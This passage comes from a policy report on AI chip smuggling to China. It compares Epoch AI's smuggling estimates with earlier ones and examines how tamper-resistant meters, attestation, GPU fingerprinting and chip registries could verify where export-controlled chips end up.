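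The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each usually selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when Washington had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in those months. Epoch also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scales the total up to include the rest. The model's median estimate is 700,000 smuggled chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

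Epoch averages the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion model because its cases are better documented. Averaging narrows the interval, since a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two models' errors are independent, and they may not be, because both models use five of the same cases and draw on the same press investigations.

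Epoch considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. The diversion model alone does not justify that confidence, because under that model there is a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Which assumption matters most

The detection rate matters far more than any single case. With the same 153,000 H100-equivalents as a starting point, the total changes as follows:

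| Share of diversion detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The range from 10 to 80 per cent reproduces almost all of the diversion model's interval. By comparison, leaving out Megaspeed lowers the 25 per cent figure from 612,000 to about 434,000.

Little evidence supports any particular detection rate. Epoch AI bases its median of about 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent. It argues that investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The Earthmade case fits that argument, since the alleged sales were two to three years old at the time of the arrest. Epoch gives the upper end of its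 range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a footnote.

Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the same point about hidden volume in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). If half of the trade is hidden, the total is twice the known volume, and if 90 per cent is hidden, it is ten times the known volume. He also says that the known schemes set a minimum for the total. That would be true of proven cases, but most of the allegations behind Epoch's figure of 282,000 have not been tested in court, so Epoch rightly does not treat it as a minimum.

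Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist at CNAS covered 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians and 90 per cent intervals from Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
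| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The medians differ partly because the two estimates are based on different mixes of chips. For 2025, Epoch estimates 30 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk does but 54 per cent more computing capacity, because it assumes about half the chips were Blackwells. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times's reporting support a large share of Blackwells.

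The intervals also differ because the estimates treat variation among sellers differently. For CNAS, the main uncertainty is how much a typical seller sells, which could vary nearly sixtyfold, while the number of sellers could vary only fourfold. CNAS drew one average volume and applied it to every seller, so an extreme draw moved the whole total. If each seller's volume varied independently, high and low draws would cancel out and the total would look too precise. Epoch combined one shock common to the market with separate variation for each seller, which made its 2024 interval narrower than CNAS's. ChinaTalk's 2025 interval is the narrowest, which is hard to justify because the press published fewer counts of sellers that year.

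The overlap between the three estimates is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used the CNAS ranges in its resale model. No one has yet published an independent count from inside China. Permit documents for 39 Chinese data centres listed more than 115,000 restricted Hopper chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, but the documents show what the builders wanted, not what they obtained.

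### Nvidia's view that known diversion is negligible

Nvidia insisted for years that there was no black market for its products, according to The Straits Times, and its chief executive once argued that the newest systems were too big to smuggle. The rack in Shanghai, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, is evidence against the second claim. By October 2026 Nvidia's position had shifted, and it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, as Infobae reported in Spanish.

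The claim can be tested against Epoch AI's figures, which imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents lawfully or from its own factories by the end of 2025. The result depends on how much proof a case needs before it counts as known:

| What counts as known diversion | H100-equivalents | Relative to China's other capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment | about 29,000 | 2% |
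| All of Epoch's cases except Megaspeed | 171,000 | 14% |
| All of Epoch's cases | 282,000 | 24% |

The first row assumes that those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest of Company-1's purchases. Nvidia's description is exaggerated but not absurd on that narrow count, and it is wrong on the second count, which leaves out the most doubtful case. Epoch estimates that all the H20s China imported before the April 2025 restriction, which cost almost $18 billion, were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The cases without Megaspeed come to more than three-quarters of that.

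Nvidia's statement also covers only detected diversion. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity even at the low end of Epoch's interval, and about a third at the median.

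## Designing a meter that its operator cannot falsify

The company that a data-centre meter monitors also has physical control of it. If that company wants to hide missing chips, it can open the case, cut the power, feed in a false signal or bribe the technician who services the meter. Engineers must therefore design the meter to withstand deliberate interference by the company, as well as the heat and vibration that ordinary instruments withstand.

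### What the meter needs

A household electricity meter has the same problem, because the customer has it at home and saves money if it reads low. The easiest way to cheat is to leave the meter intact and run a wire around it. The sensor therefore has to be placed where nothing it is supposed to measure can bypass it.

A sealed enclosure protects the sensor and the electronics. The cable between them also needs protection, because a false signal on the cable produces a false reading even when the enclosure is intact.

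A digital meter should sign each reading with a secret key so that the recipient can check that the reading came from that meter and that nobody has altered it since. Anyone who extracts the key can sign whatever numbers they like, so the key must stay inside a component that resists probing. Even a valid signature does not prove that the reading is true, because a genuine meter will sign a false figure if someone bypasses it with a wire.

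The meter also needs a clock that the operator cannot change. Otherwise the operator could pass off last month's readings as this month's. A verifier can block the simplest version of this attack by sending a new random number with each request and having the meter sign it along with the reading, because no old reading would contain that number.

The log must show deletions. If each entry has a number and a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. But removing the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks intact, so the meter must regularly send its latest entry number to the verifier, who will notice if 5,200 arrives after 5,300.

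A battery and some memory let the meter keep recording through a power cut and send the backlog later. Without them, the meter would record nothing during an outage, and the operator could blame the gap on the power cut. The log should record when each outage began and ended.

Calibration means comparing the meter with a more accurate reference and correcting it. Whoever does this can make the meter read 2 per cent low without breaking a seal, so someone other than the operator should calibrate it.

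Finally, the verifier needs a second measurement to compare with the first, preferably made by a different method and under someone else's control. An electricity company can compare the total of all the meters in a street with the current leaving the local transformer. It must decide beforehand how large a difference it will investigate. A limit below the instruments' normal error causes constant false alarms, but a high limit lets a thief take more electricity without triggering an investigation.

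### Oil meters at a change of owner

When crude oil changes owner at a terminal, the buyer and seller use a custody-transfer meter to settle the bill. Iraq lacked working meters of this kind at many points. In a turbine meter, one common type, the oil turns a rotor inside the pipe, and a pick-up produces a pulse as each blade passes. Each pulse represents a small, fixed volume. Many turbine meters have two slightly offset pick-ups so that the electronics can detect missing or extra pulses.

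Calculating the amount to pay for requires the crude's temperature and water content as well as the pulse count. Crude expands by a little under 0.1 per cent for each degree Celsius, so a flow computer converts the measured volume to the volume at a standard temperature. A sampler draws off small quantities to measure how much of the liquid is water.

The reference device, called a prover, is a length of pipe with a precisely known volume between two detector switches. The oil pushes a ball or piston from one switch to the other. If the known volume is 50.00 barrels and the meter registers 49.90 during the run, the correction, called the meter factor, is 50.00 ÷ 49.90 = 1.002. The flow computer multiplies later readings by this factor. Technicians commonly make five runs and accept the result if the runs agree to within 0.05 per cent. The buyer and seller can both send witnesses.

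A well-kept system measures oil to within about 0.25 per cent. At Iraq's 2006 export rate of about 1.5 million barrels a day and a price of $50 a barrel, an error of that size is 3,750 barrels or $187,500 a day, and about $68 million a year. Random errors largely cancel out over a year, but if the meter always reads low, the seller loses money every day. The gap between the two estimates of Iraq's production was at least 19 times the normal error of such meters.

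An operator can under-report by 0.25 per cent without touching the rotor, by making the thermometer read about 3 °C too high. The flow computer then attributes part of the volume to expansion. All the instruments that feed the calculation therefore need protection.

The oil trade's best protection against false meter readings is that buyers and sellers have opposing interests. The seller loses if the meter reads low and the buyer loses if it reads high, so each has a reason to check the other. A diverted chip sale may have no such conflict, because both sides can profit from the same false figure. In that case, a third party has to do the checking.

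### The European smart tachograph

A tachograph records how long a truck has been driven. European Union law limits drivers' hours, and hauliers can cut their prices by breaking those limits. Staff make up 30 to 40 per cent of their operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). About six million vehicles had tachographs at the end of 2010, and each device was in the possession of the people it monitored.

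A digital tachograph has a motion sensor, usually at the gearbox, and a recording unit in the cab. An approved workshop pairs the two electronically and then seals them. Once paired, the unit rejects signals from any other sensor, and the sensor encrypts the signal it sends. The unit stores the driver's hours in its own memory and on the driver's personal card.

Encryption protects the signal on the cable, but a magnet placed against the sensor can corrupt the measurement before it is encrypted. The trick was so well known that television programmes in the Netherlands, Italy and France explained it.

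Since June 2019, new trucks have carried a "smart" tachograph, which uses a satellite receiver as a second source of motion data. If the satellite positions show the truck moving while the gearbox sensor shows it standing still, the unit records a conflict. *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* found that a cheat now has to falsify both sources at once and make them agree. Inside GNSS's *Speed Verification in the Smart Tachograph* reached the same conclusion from several hours of driving in three vehicles. This small trial shows that fraud became harder, but it does not establish that fraud became rare.

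Ordinary satellite signals are easy to imitate. Version 2 of the smart tachograph, required in new trucks since August 2023, uses an authentication service from Europe's Galileo satellites. The satellites broadcast codes that let a receiver check that the navigation data are genuine. The codes do not stop someone from recording a genuine signal and replaying it later, so the tachograph still needs its other sensor and its clock. Because the service was late, manufacturers had to supply the first units without authentication, for workshops to upgrade later, according to the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, 2023).

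Version 2 also records border crossings automatically. Each entry contains the countries the truck is leaving and entering, the position and its accuracy, the date and time, the odometer reading, and whether the position was authenticated. The unit stores one copy in the truck and another on the driver's card, so anyone who wants to delete an entry has to alter both copies.

The most important event for cargo is unloading, but the tachograph stores the position where it happens only if the driver enters that it is taking place. A driver diverting a crate of chips could leave out that entry, and the tachograph would still show an accurate route for the truck.

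Officers can read part of the record by short-range radio as a truck passes. The unit transmits warnings such as the number of power interruptions in the last ten days, the latest attempted security breach and any conflict between the sensors. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants advise officers to treat these as reasons to stop a truck, not as proof of an offence.

The version 2 unit costs about €600 to €900 before tax, and €1,700 to €2,200 with installation and calibration in Latvia, according to BB.LV's *€2,000 per truck* (2026). The workshop's labour therefore probably costs more than the device in many trucks.

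### How often people cheat the tachograph

The published figures are old. In 2007 and 2008, officers found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks. The European Commission took this to mean that tachographs were being misused or manipulated in 3 per cent of the trucks. Misuse includes driving without a card or with somebody else's. European police and inspection bodies told the Commission informally that magnets and similar devices accounted for about 30 per cent of tachograph offences. Together, these figures suggest physical manipulation in about 1 per cent of checks.

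The true rate could be well above or below that. Officers tend to stop trucks that look suspicious, which raises the figure, and they miss well-hidden devices, which lowers it. British authorities, also informally, reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their checks. The Commission assumed 2 per cent for the whole fleet but translated this into 45,000 vehicles, which is less than 1 per cent of six million. Most trucks still had the older tachograph with a paper disc, so none of these numbers measures how often people defeat the smart version.

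The Commission's explanation of how people cheated is more useful than its rates. Seals had no common minimum standard, some were easy to forge, and fakes were sold online. Some hauliers sealed parts that did not need seals, because poorly informed officers would otherwise fine them. Drivers could report a card lost and get another from a different country. Independent calibration is a safeguard only if the calibrator is honest, and an estimated 30 per cent of the workshops that had serviced the older tachographs had been involved in fraud. Authorities tried to exclude these workshops when they approved others for the digital kind.

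Independent testing has not caught every flaw either. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires security certification of the smart tachograph's components. Yet in 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* listed vulnerable models from both Stoneridge and Continental, which together supply effectively the whole European market. The updates became mandatory in July and September, but operators can wait until a truck's next inspection. According to trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*, that inspection may be a calibration done every two years. A truck calibrated just before the start date could therefore run the vulnerable software for almost two more years.

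Stoneridge is paying for its updates, while Continental's business, now called Aumovio, sells vouchers for them. The hauliers' organisation IRU (2026) objects that operators should not pay to repair a device that authorities had already approved. A chip meter's sales contract would need to settle who pays for updates. The meter would also need a faster way to get them, because with one dominant designer, a single flaw could affect most of the controlled chips.

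### The FIPS 140-3 security levels

Tachographs have their own certification scheme. For devices that hold secret keys, the US government uses a general standard, FIPS 140-3, set out in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard has four security levels and takes its detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, accredited independent laboratories test the products, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results.

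The levels apply to eleven areas, including software and key management. The table gives the physical requirements as summarised in AMD's guide to the standard, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024). Each level adds to the requirements of the one listed above it.

| Level | Physical requirements | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | None specifically against tampering |
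| 2 | Visible traces of tampering, and a casing that hides the inner workings | Tamper-evident |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings, individually identifiable seals, and immediate erasure of unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover | Tamper-resistant, and tamper-responding at covers and doors |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults | Tamper-responding throughout |

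At level 3, the maker must also show that extreme operating conditions, such as an abnormal voltage, do not compromise the device. The current version of the standard introduced requirements on non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from changes in power consumption.

Level 2 might suit a meter that inspectors visit often, but one that spends years in a data centre needs at least level 3, and level 4 if the operator could gain by cutting through the side of the case. NIST describes settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. A data centre's guards work for the operator, so from the verifier's point of view it counts as unprotected.

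NIST states that conformance to the standard does not guarantee that a particular device is secure, and it names hackers, political activists and economic competitors as the expected attackers. A state intelligence service might help to defeat a chip meter, and it has greater resources than most of these. The standard also covers only the part of the device that holds the keys, so a level 4 module will sign a false reading from a bypassed sensor.

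The stated aim is to make an attack cost more than it could gain. For chips, the cost has to rise with the number of chips. If a $1 million attack yields a secret shared by 10,000 meters, it costs $100 per meter, which is trivial beside a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If each meter has its own key and extracting one costs $5,000, compromising all 10,000 costs $50 million. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes applying this principle to export rules by having BIS allow larger exports of chips whose security features are costly to remove, for example because the work grows in proportion to the number of chips.

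### From measuring a flow to counting chips

An honest count of chips can be exact because they come in whole numbers, whereas even an honest oil meter is slightly wrong because oil has no natural units. An error of 0.25 per cent, which is good for oil, would hide 25 chips in a shipment of 10,000. At the price in the alleged Earthmade order for 27 servers, those chips and their share of the servers would be worth about $880,000. Chips also have serial numbers, so an investigator can ask about particular missing chips, which is impossible with barrels of crude.

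A verifier can count chips at three points on the way to the user.

| Where | Who supplies the count | What it covers | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory gate | The designer and its contractors | Chips made and sold, by serial number | Unrecorded output, or replacements entered as new sales |
| Customs | The company that declares the shipment | Goods by description, value and weight | A false description, or servers listed without the chips inside |
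| Rack | The operator, or a visiting inspector | Chips present on that day | Replicas, unvisited rooms, or chips borrowed from another site |

The factory gate is the best place to start counting AI chips, because very few companies make them. AI chips accounted for less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The designer also has a commercial reason to count accurately, since it charges for each chip. But a count at the factory gate does not show where the chips go afterwards.

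Comparing the counts narrows down where a loss occurred. If 10,000 chips leave the factory, customs records 10,000 at import and an inspector finds 9,400 in the racks, the missing 600 probably disappeared after import. If customs recorded only 9,400, investigators should start with the shipment. The comparison works only when the counts refer to the same chips. Matching lists of serial numbers would confirm that they do, but the published totals for Megaspeed did not include such lists.

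An operator can also bypass a count at the rack by keeping chips out of the room where the inspector counts, much as a wire can bypass an electricity meter. It can falsify the count with replica servers, like those in the Super Micro case. Measuring electricity use would expose replicas, because an H100 can draw up to 700 watts. At full load, 1,000 of them need about 700 kilowatts before cooling, while a hall of empty cases needs almost none. Power readings would not reveal 90 missing chips among 2,690, because ordinary changes in workload would hide a difference of 3 per cent.

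### Counters on the chip

Some researchers want to put a meter inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design they call compute accounting, in which a counter would record clock cycles or some other sign of computing activity. A protected area of the chip would sign the total with a secret key unique to that chip. The verifier would receive the matching public key before the measurements began and could use it to check that each total came from the right chip.

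The counter would be hard to bypass because it sits beside the computation it measures. Deciding what it should count is more difficult. Clock cycles show how long a chip has been running, but an idle chip can accumulate them as fast as a busy one. Counting arithmetic operations is a closer measure of the work done, but different kinds of operation need different weights, and the counting must not slow the chip down. O'Gara and colleagues list the choice of measure as an open research question.

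Totals from many chips could show whether a company had trained an unusually large AI model. A US executive order, which a later president revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is:

10,000 chips × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

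That is about a third of the reporting threshold. Three data centres of this size working on the same model would together pass it. O'Gara and colleagues identify splitting the work this way as a likely form of evasion. An operator could also add irrelevant calculations to disguise the kind of work a chip was doing, or attack the counter and the protected area around it.

More ambitious meters would distinguish AI training from other work, or prove that a developer had used or avoided particular data. These would reveal more and need more research. Steady use near peak speed and heavy traffic between chips can suggest a large training run, and network switches could measure that traffic separately. But a developer who knows these signs can change the pattern.

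A usage counter is of limited help in verifying a transfer, because a chip smuggled to China would keep counting correctly. If its signed totals stopped arriving, the verifier could not tell whether the chip was switched off, broken, disconnected or gone. A counter also could not show whether a data centre had broken the November 2026 rule on remote access, because it records how much work a chip did, not which customer ordered it.

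The technology is also immature. Nvidia's H100 already has hardware to protect work running on a single chip, which could serve as a building block, but extending that protection to large groups of chips is still an open problem. rebuilding.tech lists metering among the features that could qualify a chip for easier export, but says some of these features will probably need years of research. Its draft rule requires location checks or limits on a chip's usefulness, but does not separately require a usage counter.

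Even a perfect counter would report only on its own chip. An operator with 10,000 chips could submit signed totals from 9,000 and omit the rest, and every signature would be valid. For the verifier to notice the missing 1,000, someone other than the operator must give it a list of the chips that should be reporting.

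## Giving each chip an identity and keeping the account

To notice that an operator has left 1,000 chips out of its reports, a verifier needs a list of the chips and a way to tell them apart. Each chip can have a printed serial number and a secret key stored inside it. It may also have a measurable fingerprint, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same design.

| Identity | Works without power | What a cheat must do | State of the technology |
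|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Yes | Copy a label or move it | In general use |
| Secret key | No | Extract the key, or forward the check to the real chip elsewhere | Built into current AI chips |
| Fingerprint | No | Imitate the chip fast enough, or forward the check to the real chip elsewhere | Tested on 24 chips |

### Serial numbers

An inspector can read a serial number on a chip still in its crate, and an investigator can search for it in company papers, as Bloomberg did with the rack in Shanghai. But the number identifies only the label. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on the replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a smuggler could strip the identifier from one chip and attach it to another. They advise inspectors to look for damaged or replaced stickers and to check that the equipment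 works.

Racks, servers, circuit boards and chips can each have a serial number. Someone could replace a server's chips with older ones without changing the number on its case, so the records must list the chips inside each server as well as the server itself.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick first check and attestation to confirm the result. Attestation is a chip's proof of its identity and state, signed with its secret key. It takes longer, since someone has to power the chip on.

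### Attestation, step by step

The chip's secret key has a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signature, but only the secret key can produce it. The check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number together with a description of its state, such as the version of its built-in software, and sends the reply. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the number is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an old reply.
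3. The verifier checks that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip supplies a certificate, in which the maker links that key to that chip. Another certificate vouches for the key that signed this one, and the chain continues up to the maker's root key, which the verifier already has and trusts.
4. The verifier looks up the certificates on a revocation list, where the maker publishes those it has withdrawn, for instance because someone has stolen a key.

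A reply that passes all these checks shows that something with the right key answered, but not where the answer came from. A data centre in Malaysia could forward the challenge to the real chip in China and pass back a valid reply, so verifiers also need to time the exchange.

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors they had physical access to. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. An operator who copied a chip's key could sell the chip and leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the challenges. The revocation list would not help until somebody discovered that the key had been copied. The maker's signing keys are an even more valuable target, because a thief could use them to certify any number of chips that don't exist.

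Revocation also has less effect on a chip than on a phone. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, compares attestation with the identification number that every mobile phone sends to the network. The network checks the number against a blocklist and refuses to connect phones reported stolen. An AI chip can compute without a network's permission, so a revoked chip keeps working unless its designer has added a lock.

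### Fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies a chip without a stored key that someone could steal. Tee and Happel propose running a measuring program on every chip before sale, recording the results, and running the program again later. In their program, the chip's processing units all try to increase a shared counter at once, and each unit records the value it finds. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip.

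The verifier also sends a seed, a number that determines which strands of computation take part and how long each waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an operator cannot store one answer and send it every time. To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their entries, ignoring the signs. For example, the fingerprints (3, 7, 5) and (4, 7, 3) are 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 apart.

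They rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the register and the other two as later checks. They repeated the comparison for the different ways of dividing the runs.

| Method | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
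| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In this test, the program only had to pick the closest of 24 GPUs, and close matches would be far more common among 100,000. Even if accuracy stayed at 98.8 per cent, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200. Despite the perfect score with two runs, the true error rate could still be 1.5 per cent. The program also always chose one of the registered GPUs, so the accuracy figures don't measure how reliably it would reject an unregistered decoy.

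Tee and Happel say researchers still have to establish whether a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles, temperature changes and years of use. A chip registry has to recognise a chip for years, whereas earlier work on fingerprinting had a less demanding purpose. Bitdefender's *Researchers Discover How to Use GPU-Based Fingerprinting for User Tracking* describes DrawnApart, a technique for tracking people across the web, which its developers tried on 2,550 devices. Combined with an existing method, it extended the average tracking time from 17.5 days to 28.

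The method's security is also unproven. It fails if an operator can simulate the chip or speed up the program enough to hide the signal's longer journey. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so making it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel about 2,900 kilometres and back. That is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong.

Preparing the register would take time too. The verifier needs a fresh seed for every check, and the factory must measure the chip with each seed in advance, which hasn't been done for chips already sold. At eight runs per seed, weekly checks over five years would require about 1.7 hours of measurement per chip, and daily checks would require almost 12 hours.

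For now, a fingerprint would be more useful as a second check on the secret key than as a replacement for it. Someone who had copied the key would also have to imitate the fingerprint.

### What a chip registry would contain

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run the central registry of chips, partly so that officials can compare companies' reports and spot patterns of diversion. IAPS's list of details to record includes the chip's identifier, the company that bought it, and the place or country of deployment.

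To follow a chip through its working life, the registry would need somewhat more, and it should not depend on one company for every entry. The entries could be divided like this:

| Field | Who enters it | Who or what can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, model and public key | Chip designer | The chip, by attestation |
| Server and rack containing the chip | Server builder | An inspector |
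| Owner | Seller | Buyer |
| Licence and authorised location | BIS | The licence itself |
| Date and place of installation | Data-centre operator | The chip's first signed reply, or an inspector |
| Status, such as in use, under repair, missing or scrapped | Current holder | The company that receives the chip |

BIS would need to read the whole registry. An auditor would need only the entries for the sites under audit, and an operator only its own. Competitors should see none of these entries, because they would reveal who had bought how many chips and where the chips were. The US government already withholds export filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform through which accredited auditors could see the relevant filings.

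A buyer of second-hand chips needs much less information. Given a serial number, the registry could show only whether the chip is clear to sell or has been reported missing. An honest buyer could then avoid diverted chips without seeing any chip's ownership history.

BIS could publish every public key without helping a forger, because nobody can sign with one. But fingerprint measurements would have to stay secret, because a thief who had them could program a decoy to send the same answers.

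### Resale, repair and scrapping

At resale, the seller would name the buyer, and the buyer would confirm that the chips had arrived. The seller should remain responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms, because otherwise it could escape responsibility by naming a company that had no part in the sale. Confirmation offers little protection if the buyer is a front for the seller, so the verifier should also request a signed reply from the chips at their new site. BIS would have to check whether the sale needed a licence, even if both companies were in the same country.

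When a chip goes out for repair, the operator would record its destination and expected return date. An overdue chip would prompt an inquiry. If the repair shop is in another country, the shipment could count as a re-export. If the shop moves a working chip to a new board with a new label, the registry should keep the chip's identity and change the board's.

A warranty replacement creates two entries, one for the chip that leaves and one for the chip that arrives. If the supplier records only the new chip, the old one can disappear from the account while it still works.

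Scrapping is the hardest event to verify. A dead chip cannot sign a challenge or produce a fingerprint, so the verifier has only the serial number, which is the easiest identity to fake. An operator could buy a cheap broken chip, attach a working chip's serial number to it, hand it in as scrap and sell the working chip. Some failing chips may still be able to sign, and the operator should get a final reply from those before removing them. For the rest, someone independent needs to examine the chip itself before it is destroyed.

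### How ordinary replacements can hide losses

The best published replacement rate comes from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs, described by Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Avellar and Grunewald, citing that research, put physical replacements at about 0.45 per cent of the GPUs a year. A site with 100,000 chips would therefore record:

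100,000 × 0.0045 = 450 legitimate removals a year

If the operator recorded 900 retirements instead, it could sell 450 working chips and its material balance would still be zero. At the price in the alleged Earthmade order, about $35,000 per chip including a share of the server's price, those chips would be worth almost $16 million.

An inspector would need to know the normal rate to tell whether 900 retirements were unusual. In a fleet of 1,056 GPUs, 0.45 per cent is only about five chips a year. One more failure a year in Illinois would raise the expected number at the larger site from 450 to about 545. BIS could hardly accuse an operator of smuggling over a difference of 95 chips, although they would be worth more than $3 million.

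Commercial data centres may also have a different rate. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,168 GPUs including a less powerful model, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found that Delta's H100s were busy only about 20 per cent of the time because the university had not yet put them into full operation. Heavier use might cause more failures. On Delta's older GPUs, the most serious memory faults occurred mostly during testing, before normal service, so a new site could have many removals in its first months and few afterwards.

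The remedy is to ask for evidence of each retirement instead of judging the total. At 450 chips a year, the site would retire about nine a week, few enough for the supplier or an independent auditor to collect and examine every one.

Faults can also make a chip look missing when nobody has removed it. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time on average. At the same rate, about 500 chips at a 100,000-chip site would be unavailable at any moment. One failure on Delta took 23 hours to clear, from when staff stopped sending the server new work until it had restarted. The verifier should therefore repeat an unanswered challenge over several days before treating a chip as missing.

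### What BIS required of validated data centres

BIS has already written a simpler account into its rules for approved data centres. Under the original rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), an approved operator, called a validated end user, could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to report twice a year on its current inventory, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, how it was using its computing power, and who its customers were. It also had to let officials review its records on site.

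Companies that re-exported chips to these data centres had to report the quantities separately. BIS could therefore compare what a re-exporter said it had shipped with what the data centre said it had received.

In January 2025, BIS expanded these duties as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of controls on AI chips and the most advanced AI models. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February and August. The operator had to account for chips that were lost, damaged, relocated or resold, or that had failed, which the original list of report contents did not mention. It also needed disposal procedures that others could verify.

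| | BIS scheme, as expanded in 2025 | Chip registry |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Quantities and types of chips at each site | Each chip, by its identifier |
| Removals | Information on attrition, by cause | A separate entry and evidence for each chip |
| Timing | Twice a year | At each sale, move, repair or retirement |
| Source of entries | Mostly the data-centre operator | Both parties to each transfer, and the chip where possible |

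The expanded scheme would have given BIS the figure for retired chips in the material balance, but that figure would still have come from the operator. The supplement did not ask for serial numbers in these reports, so if an operator had reported 900 failures, BIS could have questioned the total but would have had no list of chips to look for. A chip that vanished in early February might also have gone unreported until August.

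One requirement in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* came closer to independent evidence. Companies seeking approval for sites in a single country had to explain how they could verify that their chips had not left that country. BIS gave the example of timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

BIS never properly tested the expanded duties. In May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But Supplement No. 10 was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

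### Resellers outside US reach

The BIS scheme largely avoided the problem of resale by restricting it. A validated data centre could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and needed separate permission to re-export them. Most AI chips do not go to such tightly controlled buyers, and many pass through several resellers before anyone installs them.

The registry can lose track of a chip each time it is resold. Nvidia and the server builders can enter their own sales, and BIS can make this a condition of a licence. If a distributor in Singapore then sells the chips to a small firm in Malaysia, which sells them to another firm, the later entries depend on companies that may have no staff or property in the United States. Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to cover re-exports but doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate. They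 leave indirect sales out of their proposed checks on export documents for a similar reason.

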